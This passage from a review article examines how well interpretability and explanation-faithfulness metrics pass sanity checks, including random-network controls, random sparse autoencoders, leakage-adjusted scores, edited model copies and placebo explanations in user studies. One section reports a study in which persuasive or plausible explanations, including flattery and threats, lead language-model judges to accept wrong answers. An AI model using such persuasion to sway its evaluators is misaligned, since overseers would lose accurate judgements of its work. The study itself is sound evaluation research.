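The entropy version clearly improves on the original for handwritten digits but barely does for photographs. MetaQuantus measures consistency, so even the larger gains don't show that the repaired tests identify better explanations.

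The toy model also casts doubt on the entropy version's main assumption. If the histogram has one bin for each whole number, the correct scores 4, 2, 1 and 0 fall into four different bins, so their entropy is the highest that four scores can have. If the random coefficients are 3, 3, 1 and 0, the entropy falls by a quarter and the score is −0.25, although both explanations are correct.

Every method in the study, including guided backprop, gave somewhat different explanations when the network was random. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much an explanation should change, which none of these tests can determine without the right explanation for the random network.

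### Descriptions of an untrained language model

An untrained network can also test a metric. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this for the automated scores that researchers use to judge sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on five versions of the models:

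- Trained: the ordinary model.
- All weights random: Gaussian noise replaces the weights, with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix.
- Embeddings kept: the same, except that the model keeps its trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token, a word or word fragment) and the matching output weights.
- Before training: the model's original starting weights.
- Noise input: the trained model receives a new random list of numbers each time a token occurs, so no token has a consistent representation.

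Each autoencoder was trained on 100 million tokens of text and had 64 times as many features as the layer had dimensions, with 32 active at a time. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, described each feature based on texts that activated it. In the fuzzing test, the same model then judged whether marked words fitted the description.

For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained version and the three random versions overlapped, while the noise-input version scored close to chance. In many settings, the autoencoders also reconstructed the activity of trained and random versions similarly well. Training the autoencoders on a billion tokens gave similar results in a subset of the experiments.

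Trained and random models did not always score alike. Random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, and the gap between trained and random versions narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work in which description scores clearly separated trained and random one-layer transformers, and another study in which autoencoders extracted much more structure from a trained chess model than from a random one.

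They also found a difference between trained and random models that the description scores did not show. For each feature, they calculated the entropy of its activation across tokens, which is 0 if the feature responds to a single token and rises as its activation spreads over more of them. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. It stayed lower in random models, so many of their features probably responded to only one or a few tokens.

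Entropy can't replace the description score, because a feature that responds to unrelated tokens looks as varied as one that responds to an abstract idea. The noise-input version had high entropy at every layer, but its features had poor descriptions, so the two measures are more informative together.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found high description scores for a random GPT-2. It proposes a different check, which is to train the autoencoder again from a new starting point and see whether the same features recur. Features from the random model did not. This is slightly surprising if the features represent single tokens, because the same tokens are available each time. But GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and the smallest autoencoders had 16,384 features, so two autoencoders could have learned features for different tokens.

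Some metrics do distinguish trained models from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for readable features in a model's raw dimensions, without an autoencoder, and repeats the search on one random version of each model.

| Model | Trained | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 |

Guessing would score 0.5, and the paper attributes the random models' higher scores to similarities between token embeddings that persist through the random layers. With a threshold of 0.75, the search found none of the 175 features in the random Qwen and Gemma models, and 11 in the random Mistral model.

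### Random autoencoders

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder's encoder determines how strongly each feature is active, and its decoder gives each feature a direction. Adding up the active features' directions, weighted by their activations, reconstructs the model's activity. The researchers built three controls:

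- Random decoder: the directions are random and never change, while the encoder learns.
- Nearly random decoder: each direction can move during training, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
- Random encoder: the weights that determine when a feature activates are random and fixed, while the activation threshold and the decoder learn.

They tested the controls on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with several types of autoencoder. On most measures, the nearly random decoder scored close to what full training achieved. In one type of autoencoder, it explained 79 per cent of the variance in the model's activity, compared with 85 per cent with full training. In another, a language model using the feature descriptions classified texts with an accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90 with full training.

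The fully random parts did worse on some measures. The random decoder explained 58 per cent of the variance and the random encoder 60 per cent. Only about 30 per cent of the random encoder's features had a description accuracy above 0.7.

The researchers also tested causal editing, which changes a model's features so that, for example, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the city's language. The random decoder scored between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for full training. The nearly random decoder reached 0.78 in one setting, higher than full training.

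"Nearly random" overstates how random a direction is when its cosine similarity with its random starting direction is 0.8. A direction of length 1 at this limit can be written as 0.8r + 0.6u, where r is the starting direction and u is a direction of length 1 at right angles to r. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any target direction is nearly at right angles to r. Training can therefore give the feature a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the target, whereas a purely random direction would have one close to 0. The encoder can also learn freely. This control's good results show that the metrics don't require precise directions, but not that they reward autoencoders that have learned nothing.

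The probing results are stronger evidence against a metric. In sparse probing, the evaluator finds the single feature that best identifies a concept, such as positive sentiment, and trains a simple classifier on it. In one setting, the random decoder and the fully trained autoencoder both reached an accuracy of 0.70, and the random encoder reached 0.65. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder with tens of thousands of features will contain some that match a concept by chance.

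They also created an oracle by generating artificial activity in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When every direction was equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. One of these three autoencoders matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent. When some directions were much rarer than others, all four types explained 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the directions and the others between 7 and 9 per cent. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

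### Testing against many random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes using the untrained network in a standard statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. Their analysis didn't correct for the large number of comparisons, so it found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs.

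The proposed test applies the same explanation method and metric to the trained network and to many random ones. It then calculates a p-value with Basu and Chakraborty's formula, but counts random networks instead of random rationales. The paper applies the test to probes, which are simple models that predict a property of a text from a network's activity, using 100 random networks each time.

When predicting the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT model easily beat guessing, but none was significantly better than probes on random versions of BERT. The trained model's advantage grew in the later layers, so training may still have added something. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random versions.

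The paper claims too much when it says that no such artefacts can remain if the random networks have entirely new weights. A test at the 5 per cent level still gives false alarms, and testing every layer makes them more likely. The simplest correction for BERT's 12 layers would require a p-value of at most 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. Even if none of the 100 random networks scored as well as the trained one, the p-value would be 1/101, or about 0.0099, so no layer could pass. The test would need at least 239 random networks.

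### Real structure in a random network

An explanation of a feature in a random network can score highly because it is correct. The token "Paris" has the same embedding wherever it occurs, and random layers can turn that embedding into a recognisable pattern of activity. A feature that responds to this pattern is responding to "Paris", so a description that mentions Paris is correct.

Heap and colleagues show how such structure can survive. Suppose an input x combines a few active features from a long list z, so that x = Dz + e, where the columns of D are the features' directions and e is noise. Multiplying by random weights W gives

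Wx = (WD)z + We

The directions have changed, but the same features are active. The structure also appeared to persist in small experiments with an extra non-linear step. The output of a random network was fairly sparse even when its input was Gaussian noise, so the network's design may itself add structure. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in language models.

The noise-input control supports this reply. Scores fell almost to chance when tokens no longer had consistent embeddings, so the metric distinguishes accurate descriptions from inaccurate ones. It measures whether a description matches a feature's activations, not whether the feature came from training, so it is a mistake to treat a high score as evidence of learned computation.

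The reply doesn't work when the claim is about a computation that the network can't perform. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) examines a metric for whether a network implements a given algorithm. The evaluator fits an alignment map, a function that translates between the network's activity and the algorithm's variables, then uses interchange interventions to check the match. With sufficiently complex maps, the metric gave almost perfect scores even to networks that could not solve the task. Those networks can't have been running the algorithm correctly, so much of the match must have come from the map. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only for the fully trained network.

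For descriptions and probes, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting how much higher the trained network scores than the random ones. This difference only captures changes that the metric measures. If training replaces features for single words with equally describable features for abstract ideas, the difference in average description score is zero, even though the network has learned a great deal.

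The difference also depends on which weights are random. In one of the paper's experiments, a probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activity of Pythia-160M. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after passing through random layers. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones. But the random networks kept Pythia's trained embeddings, so much of their geographical information came from training. The comparison therefore measures what the later layers add, and measuring the full effect of training would require random embeddings too.

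## Written explanations from language models

A tester can use an attribution filled with random numbers as a negative control because it looks like any other attribution. Written explanations need different controls, since random words don't resemble an explanation. They also need different metrics because, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* points out, they are not part of the model's input, so an evaluator can't delete them from it and watch the prediction change.

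### Why random text is a poor control

Suppose a model answers "no" to the question "Is Rihanna a researcher?" because it has learned that she is a singer. A random string such as "lamp under seven quickly" is certainly not the model's reason, but a metric can give it a low score just because it makes no sense. A grammar checker would also flag the string, so the low score doesn't show that the metric can identify the model's reason. Zaman and Srivastava reject random text as a control because it can't function as a meaningful explanation.

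A better control reads like a real explanation but is empty or wrong. Testers have tried explanations that only restate the answer, were taken from other cases, were written without seeing the full input, or are true of a different model.

### Explanations that give away the answer

A vacuous explanation combines the question and answer into a statement without giving a reason. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that answers "refrigerator" when asked where mushrooms stay fresh, then explains that mushrooms stay fresh in the refrigerator. This explanation scores well on a simple simulation metric because the simulator finds the answer in the text.

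Some metrics subtract the simulator's accuracy without the explanation from its accuracy with it. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) defines one, later called RQ, which uses the correct answer as the target instead of the model's answer. The subtraction removes credit for questions the simulator could answer anyway, but an explanation that leaks the answer still gets full credit on the others.

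Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a correction, known as LAS:

1. Train a simulator, in their case the small language model T5-Base, to predict the model's answer from the input and the explanation. Hide one of the two at random during training, so that the simulator can also work with either alone.
2. Count an explanation as leaking if the simulator predicts the answer from the explanation alone.
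3. Within the leaking cases, subtract the simulator's accuracy on the input alone from its accuracy on the input and explanation together. Do the same within the non-leaking cases.
4. Average the two differences with equal weight, whatever the size of the groups.

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak. For these, the explanation raises the simulator's accuracy from 70 to 100 per cent, and for the other ten it lowers accuracy from 50 to 40 per cent. The overall gain is 26 points, but LAS is (30 − 10)/2 = 10 points.

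The adjustment can change whether a model's explanations score well. On a set of commonsense questions, the simulator predicted 92.3 per cent of answers from the explanations of a model trained to answer and explain at the same time, and 90.1 per cent from human-written explanations. The LAS was −1.3 points for the model's explanations and 14.7 for the human ones.

LAS limits the credit for leaking but doesn't remove it. In the example above, the leaking group still adds 15 points to the score. The ten non-leaking cases count as much as the other 90 combined, so a different result on one of them would move the score by five points. Groups this uneven are normal. Hase and colleagues estimate that human explanations leak the answer in about 85 per cent of the commonsense questions and 97 per cent of a set of logical inferences. They don't consider a leak a fault in itself, since a good explanation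 often makes the answer obvious. If every explanation leaks, the non-leaking group is empty and LAS is undefined.

The simulator is also only a rough substitute for a person. Three of the researchers did its task on 600 cases. Their judgements of which explanations leaked had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the simulator's, and the correlation for the effects of individual explanations was only 0.29.

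### Counting only new information

REV deals with leaks by comparing an explanation with a vacuous one instead of with the bare question. Let r be the explanation, b the vacuous statement and y the answer. Chen and colleagues train one evaluator, g, to predict the answer from r and b together, and another, g′, to predict it from b alone. Then

REV = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b)

Suppose g′ gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.80 after reading the vacuous statement, and g gives it 0.95 after reading an explanation that cold slows decay. REV is then ln(0.95/0.80) ≈ 0.17. An explanation that only repeats the vacuous statement should score about 0.

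On another set of commonsense questions, RQ and LAS gave vacuous explanations high scores, while REV gave them low ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that REV's low scores follow from its definition. Its formula subtracts the vacuous statement, so that statement can't serve as an independent test of REV.

*RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested a more direct leak. It used yes-or-no questions that require several facts, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The explanations were the relevant facts (he is a person, and people can ride horses), the sentence "The answer is True", both together, and a vacuous statement. A good metric should score the facts about the same with or without the answer, and should score both versions above the answer alone and the vacuous statement.

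| Metric | Facts | Facts and answer | Answer only | Vacuous statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RQ | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.406 | 0.376 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | undefined | 0.131 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | 0.147 | −0.005 |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.038 | 0.043 |

REV gives "The answer is True" its highest score and the facts their lowest. This can happen when the vacuous statement doesn't fully determine the evaluator's prediction, because "The answer is True" then scores well by raising the probability of the right answer. If "The answer is True" raises that probability to 1, a REV of 0.147 implies that the typical probability with the vacuous statement alone was e^(−0.147), or 0.86.

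Jiang and colleagues' metric, RORA, is meant to keep the evaluator from relying on words that leak the answer. A small classifier predicts the answer from the explanation alone, and an attribution method finds the words it relies on. A language model then rewrites those words to suit each possible answer. The researchers train the evaluator with a penalty that encourages it to predict equally well from every version, so that it gains little from the rewritten words. The score is the evaluator's gain in log probability over a second evaluator that sees only the question.

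RORA is the only metric in the table that passes, although it was built to remove leaks of this kind. Jiang and colleagues also report that it ranks explanations from four language models in the same order as human raters do. RQ gives the same order in their figures despite failing the leak controls badly, so agreement with human rankings of four models is a weak test of a metric.

Researchers also disagree about how metrics should score an explanation that leaks the answer. *FRAME* (2022), a framework for testing metrics of how consistent an explanation is with the model's answer, uses the predicted answer itself as the reference explanation. This text is a positive control for consistency metrics because no explanation could be more consistent with the answer. It would be a negative control for a metric of new information, since it adds nothing to the answer.

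Neither of these uses tests faithfulness. The facts about horses came from an annotated dataset and don't describe any model's reasoning, so a metric that ranks them first measures how well a text supports the correct answer. REV can also give a good score to an explanation of a wrong answer, and Chen and colleagues note that REV doesn't check whether the explanation is true.

### Explanations from other cases and incomplete inputs

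Swapping explanations between questions keeps their style and grammar. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) swapped explanations between the worked examples in a prompt, each of which had a question, an answer and an explanation. They compared these prompts with ones whose explanations matched the questions and came from examples with high faithfulness scores. Averaged over six benchmarks, swapping within a dataset lowered accuracy by 3.8 percentage points when the tested model had written the explanations and by 10.2 points when GPT-4o mini had written them. But on a sarcasm test, swapping the model's own explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points.

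This experiment tests whether explanations are useful in prompts, not whether they are faithful. The two faithfulness metrics that Dhaini and colleagues used disagreed on roughly half of the explanations, which shows how little two such metrics may have in common. Part of that disagreement may come from the cut-offs. One metric labelled only the top quarter of explanations as faithful. If the other labelled three quarters as faithful, the two would disagree on half of the explanations even if they ranked them all in the same order.

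Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, made control explanations by withholding information from the language model that wrote them. A classifier decided whether a statement followed from a picture, contradicted it, or did neither. The language model then explained the decision, normally from the picture, the statement and the label. In the control conditions, it received only one of the three.

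| What the writer received | LAS | Label-rationale association | Counterfactual metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.047 | 0.788 | 0.126 |
| Statement only | −0.035 | 0.561 | −0.200 |
| Picture only | −0.063 | 0.298 | −0.055 |
| Label only | 0.068 | 0.630 | −0.245 |

LAS is highest for the explanations written from the label alone, which can do little except leak the label. The full-input explanations score highest on label-rationale association, which measures whether noise in the input affects the answer and the explanation in similar ways.

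Sia and colleagues' counterfactual metric uses the explanation to rewrite the statement. If the classifier accepts "The dog is barking at the girl" and the explanation is that a dog is an animal, it should also accept "The animal is barking at the girl". The score rises as the classifier's output gets closer to the label that the explanation implies.

The label-only control may be too easy a test of this metric. An explanation written from the label alone can't refer to anything in the statement, so the rewritten statement may be nonsense. The low score could then reflect incoherence, as with random text. The full-input explanation isn't a secure positive control either, because it comes from a different network than the classification. Sia and colleagues acknowledge that complete inputs don't guarantee a faithful explanation, and claim only that the explanation is certain to be less flawed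 than one written from a single input.

### Two copies of a model with different reasons

Zaman and Srivastava's control is an explanation that is coherent, relevant and supports the right answer, but gives a false account of the tested model's reasoning. They start with a question such as "Is Paris the capital of France?" and edit two copies of a language model so that one treats Berlin as the capital and the other treats London as the capital. Both copies should answer "no", but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second.

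The tester gives both explanations to one copy and checks whether the metric gives a higher score to the one that states that copy's own reason. The metric's diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which it does, and guessing would score 0.50 if there were no ties. In the main experiments, "editing" means putting the new fact at the start of the prompt. The explanations are synthetic because the models' own explanations often failed to mention the edited fact.

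There are four tasks:

- Fact checking uses questions like the one about Paris.
- Analogy asks the model to complete "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ___". One copy can rely on both cities being capitals. In the other, an edit gives one of the countries a different capital, so the copy can rely only on which country each city is in.
- Object counting asks, for example, how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is two in the ordinary copy, and also in a copy that treats countertops as fruit and grapes as furniture.
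- Multi-hop reasoning has 200 questions that require several facts. One asks whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar, who had three children. The edits give Genghis Khan seven or eleven children instead of sixteen, so the answer stays the same.

The researchers tested seven metrics:

- Counterfactual edits: insert a random word into the question. The explanation is unfaithful if the answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention the word.
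- Simulatability: measure whether the explanation helps a small language model predict the answer.
- Early answering: cut off a third of the reasoning.
- Filler tokens: replace the reasoning with dots.
- Adding mistakes: have another model insert an error into the reasoning.
- Paraphrasing: have another model reword the reasoning.
- CC-SHAP: use Shapley values to compare how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation.

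Cutting, replacing or corrupting the reasoning should change the answer if the model depends on it, so those three metrics use the absolute change in the answer's probability as the score. Paraphrasing the reasoning should not change the answer, so the paraphrasing metric uses 1 minus that change. The table gives the diagnosticity for Qwen 2.5 7B (Q) and Gemma 2 9B (G). CC-SHAP appears twice because it applies both to explanations given after an answer and to reasoning written before it.

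| Metric | Facts, Q | Facts, G | Analogy, Q | Analogy, G | Counting, Q | Counting, G | Multi-hop, Q | Multi-hop, G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, after answer | 0.554 | 0.540 | 0.345 | 0.898 | 0.551 | 0.466 | 0.475 | 0.560 |
| Simulatability | 0.013 | 0.077 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Counterfactual edits | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
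| Early answering | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.501 | 0.300 | 0.468 | 0.286 | 0.490 | 0.465 |
| Filler tokens | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.554 | 0.551 | 0.432 | 0.266 | 0.515 | 0.470 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.580 | 0.599 | 0.579 | 0.417 | 0.440 | 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.561 | 0.509 | 0.609 | 0.581 | 0.510 | 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP, before answer | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.318 | 0.939 | 0.539 | 0.506 | 0.490 | 0.540 |

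No metric is significantly better than guessing in every column. Paraphrasing comes closest, scoring above 0.50 in all eight columns and significantly so in five, but never by much. No metric reaches significance on the multi-hop questions, partly because a score must be about 0.57 to be significant with a sample of 200. The most striking contrast is in fact checking, where the filler tokens metric scores 0.824 on Qwen and 0.280 on Gemma.

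### Weaknesses of the edited-copy test

The test assumes that the edits work. Zaman and Srivastava checked this using perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. An explanation that fits the edited facts should have lower perplexity than one that doesn't. This held for nearly all the fact-checking pairs but fewer than half of the analogy pairs. The researchers suggest that the edits conflicted with widely known facts. If a model still treats Paris as the capital of France after an edit, the supposedly unfaithful explanation may be faithful.

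Another problem with the analogy task is that its two explanations always differ in wording. One is that both cities are capitals, and the other is only that each is a city in its country. Because the second is true of both copies, the same type of explanation has to be the faithful one in every pair. A metric that favoured one phrasing would score close to 0 or close to 1, whatever it measured. This could explain why CC-SHAP scores 0.939 on Gemma and 0.318 on Qwen, so neither figure is good evidence about faithfulness.

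When the new fact is in the prompt, an explanation that repeats it will have low perplexity. The perplexity check therefore shows that the edit worked, but the model might still have reached its answer in some other way.

The high score for filler tokens depends on the details of the experiment. Each of the following changes brought its fact-checking score on the 7B Qwen model below 0.50:

| Version of the experiment | Diagnosticity of filler tokens |
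|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.824 |
| Explanations written by the model | 0.475 |
| Facts edited in the model's weights instead of the prompt | 0.459 |
| Instruction-tuned version of Qwen | 0.299 |

The last row suggests that the contrast between Qwen and Gemma is due more to training than to model family. The Gemma model was already tuned to follow instructions, and the Qwen model in the main experiment was not.

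Zaman and Srivastava conclude that the editing method makes little difference overall, because the fact-checking scores for the two methods have a correlation of 0.91. But most of this correlation comes from simulatability and counterfactual edits, which score close to zero with either method. Without those two, the correlation is −0.37.

Many of the lowest scores come from ties, which count as failures, as in Chan and colleagues' test. This rule penalises yes-or-no metrics most, and the counterfactual edits metric is the extreme case. Both explanations in a pair concern the same question and model, so the inserted word changes the answer for both or for neither. Synthetic explanations are also unlikely to mention a randomly inserted word. The two explanations should therefore nearly always tie, which made a score of 0.000 almost inevitable.

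Zaman and Srivastava also compared yes-or-no versions of four metrics with versions that use the change in probability, and found that the probability versions always had higher diagnosticity. With half credit for ties, they are clearly better for only some of the metrics. The yes-or-no version of filler tokens won 0.8 per cent of the fact-checking pairs on Qwen, so its corrected score can't exceed 0.504, far below the probability version's 0.824. The yes-or-no version of paraphrasing won 27.8 per cent, so its corrected score could be anywhere from 0.278, if all the other pairs were losses, to 0.639, if they were all ties. The probability version scored 0.561, so either version could be better, and the paper doesn't report how many pairs were ties.

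Scores based on probabilities can tie too. An instruction-tuned model may give its answer a probability so close to 1 that rounding hides any difference between two explanations. If 44 per cent of Gemma's fact-checking pairs tied, the corrected score for filler tokens would be 0.50 instead of 0.280. Without the number of ties, readers can't tell whether the metric scores unfaithful explanations higher than faithful ones or fails to separate them.

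Model size doesn't have a consistent effect either. As instruction-tuned Qwen models increased from 7 to 32 to 72 billion parameters, the diagnosticity of paraphrasing rose from 0.741 to 0.847 to 0.936 on object counting, but fell from 0.711 to 0.582 to 0.396 on analogies.

### Language models as judges

Many evaluators now ask a language model to judge an answer together with its explanation. The judge can't see how the other model reached its answer, so it can at most assess whether the explanation is accurate and convincing. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a convincing explanation leads judges to accept wrong answers.

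Their study used 14 models that can read both text and images. Each judge received an image, a question and a proposed answer, and rated the answer on a four-point scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The questions concerned medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models report things that aren't there. Of the 180 answers in the main set, 96 were wrong. The researchers kept each answer fixed and changed only the explanation that came with it:

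- Plain: a short justification written for the answer.
- Chain of thought: the reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini produced along with the answer.
- Persuasive: that reasoning rewritten with one of 41 persuasion techniques, such as flattery or threats.
- Vacuous: generic text about examining the image carefully and considering all the relevant factors.
- Mismatched: the reasoning for a different question of the same type.

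The table gives average rejection rates. The last column is the rate for wrong answers minus the rate for right ones, a simple measure of how well the judges told the two apart.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected (%) | Right answers rejected (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 23.3 | 19.1 |
| Plain | 29.7 | 12.6 | 17.1 |
| Chain of thought | 28.6 | 11.7 | 16.9 |
| Persuasive | 29.9 | 12.6 | 17.3 |
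| Vacuous | 45.5 | 25.1 | 20.4 |
| Mismatched | 74.5 | 54.0 | 20.5 |

Plausible explanations made the judges more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, but hardly changed their ability to tell them apart. Cai and colleagues reach the same conclusion using signal detection theory, which separates how well a judge discriminates from how readily it accepts answers. The effect is hard to see in overall accuracy, which fell by less than two percentage points because accepting more right answers offset most of the loss from accepting more wrong ones.

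The mismatched explanations show why a tester needs right answers as well as wrong ones. If the test had included only wrong answers, the rise from 42.4 to 74.5 per cent would have looked like better judgement. But the judges also rejected more than half of the right answers, so they were mostly reacting to an explanation that didn't fit the question.

The vacuous control helps to measure how much of an explanation's effect comes from its content. Judges accepted 36 to 39 per cent of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect" without an explanation after reading a plausible one, and 10 per cent after reading the vacuous text. Some verdicts therefore change just because the prompt does, and the plausible content accounts for the remaining 26 to 29 points.

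Both controls are easy to recognise as bad explanations. People rated how well each text read as reasoning for the answer on a five-point scale, and the controls averaged 1.9, compared with 4.5 for the chain-of-thought and persuasive explanations. The vacuous text also differs from the vacuous statements used for REV because it never mentions the answer. Another useful control would confidently restate the answer without describing the image. If it misled the judges as much as the plausible explanations did, the judges would be responding to assertion rather than apparent evidence.

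Persuasive explanations made the judges less likely to reject wrong answers, even on questions they could usually answer correctly themselves. On a set of 70 easier questions, the judges answered 93.2 per cent correctly. When shown deliberately wrong answers to these questions, they rejected 83.7 per cent without an explanation and about 77 per cent with a persuasive one. Cai and colleagues cite similar results from a 2025 study, in which persuasive language raised judges' scores for wrong solutions, and a 2026 study, in which fluent reasoning misled even strong judges.

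Some judges did not show this effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5 per cent of the wrong answers without an explanation and 67.7 per cent with a plain one, and GPT-5.6 Luna's rejection rate for wrong answers also rose. Warnings helped some of the other judges. Telling Gemma 3 12B to be conservative about accepting answers raised its rejection rate for wrong answers with persuasive explanations by 22.7 percentage points, but the same instruction lowered InternVL3.5-8B's rate by one point.

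## Placebo explanations in studies with people

Some language-model judges changed their verdicts after reading uninformative text. If people also react to empty explanations, many user studies are hard to interpret. In the usual design, one group sees a model's answers with explanations and another sees only the answers. If the group with explanations trusts the model more, the explanations may have contained useful information, or people may trust an answer more when it comes with any explanation, even an empty one.

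*LLM4Trust* (2026) reports a study in which 20 volunteers answered 12 questions with and without explanations from a language model. With explanations, their accuracy was 29 per cent higher and their confidence 25 per cent higher. If the explanations revealed the model's answer, part of the gain in accuracy could come from volunteers copying it. The extra confidence could come from having more to read.

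In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered a question alone, then saw the AI's prediction, then saw an explanation. Their average confidence at the three stages was 3.66, 3.61 and 3.81, but the explanations did not improve their accuracy beyond the prediction alone. Because the explanation always came last, seeing the same question a third time could also have raised their confidence.

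### Adding a placebo group

A placebo explanation is text that looks like an explanation but gives the reader no information about the case at hand. Researchers assign participants at random to receive no explanation, a placebo or a real explanation. The total effect then splits into two parts:

real − none = (placebo − none) + (real − placebo)

The difference in results between the placebo group and the group given no explanation is the effect of receiving any explanation, and the difference between the real-explanation and placebo groups is the effect of the content. Suppose average trust is 3.0 with no explanation, 3.8 with a placebo and 4.0 with a real explanation. Without the placebo group, the whole increase of 1.0 would seem to come from the explanation's content, which accounts for only 0.2.

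A placebo explanation can be uninformative text, such as a restatement of what the reader already knows. It can also be a real explanation taken from a different case, which testers of automatic metrics also use. A swapped explanation has the length, style and detail of a real one, but it may make false claims about the case the reader sees. Studies of heatmaps use random or unrelated highlighting.

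### From a photocopier to a diet app

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) describes its experiment as the first to test placebo explanations of an intelligent system. The design comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), in which experimenters approached 120 people at a university photocopier and asked to use it first. Some people heard only the request, some also heard an empty reason ("because I have to make copies"), and some heard a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The request counted as a small favour if the person asking had fewer pages to copy than the person at the machine. The table shows how many people agreed.

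| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% of 15 | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large | 24% of 25 | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people often respond to the form of a request without thinking about its content, but do think about it when agreeing would take some effort.

The evidence is weaker than the experiment's fame suggests. *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a blog post on statistics, combines the small and large favours and gets agreement rates of 37.5 per cent with no reason, 50 per cent with an empty reason and 62.5 per cent with a real one. The 12.5-point difference between the first two rates has a standard error of about 11 points. For small favours alone, 9 of 15 people agreed with no reason and 14 of 15 with an empty one, and Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.08. The original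 analysis reached significance by comparing the group without a reason with the other two groups combined. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), a partial replication with different reasons, did not reproduce the result. Langer and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that people are sometimes mindless.

Eiband and colleagues gave a mock-up of a diet app to 30 people with an IT background, split into three groups of ten. Participants planned meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, but the app recommended salad for lunch. One placebo explanation read "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". The real explanations described the app's calorie and nutrient calculations and its level of certainty.

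Median agreement with the statement "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations", on a five-point scale, was 3 without explanations, 4 with placebos and 5 with real explanations. On three of the other four trust questions, the medians were 3, 4 and 4, in the same order. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did.

With ten people per group, even the difference between zero and four salads has an exact p-value of 0.09. The placebo also contained some information. It told users that they would get the best result from the recommendation "since it was calculated by the algorithm". Although this reason is empty, some participants mentioned the promise of a better result when they explained their choice. If the group without explanations never saw that promise, part of the apparent placebo effect came from the information in it.

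Eiband and colleagues recommended that future studies include a placebo group, but few have. Placebo explanations have not always increased trust. Shymanski, Brue and Sen cite a 2021 study in which placebos increased trust when people thought a human had written them, but not when they thought a machine had.

### Task scores and satisfaction ratings

Two papers from late 2025 compared placebos with "actionable" explanations, which contain information that readers can use in later cases. The researchers wrote both kinds. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk solved up to ten practice chess puzzles with an assistant that recommended moves, then up to five test puzzles without it. For example, a placebo described the recommended move as "the most advantageous", while the actionable version explained that the move let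 a pawn attack the king and rook at once. Of the 97 people who attempted the test, the researchers kept 70, excluding attempts that were unfinished, very slow or full of errors.

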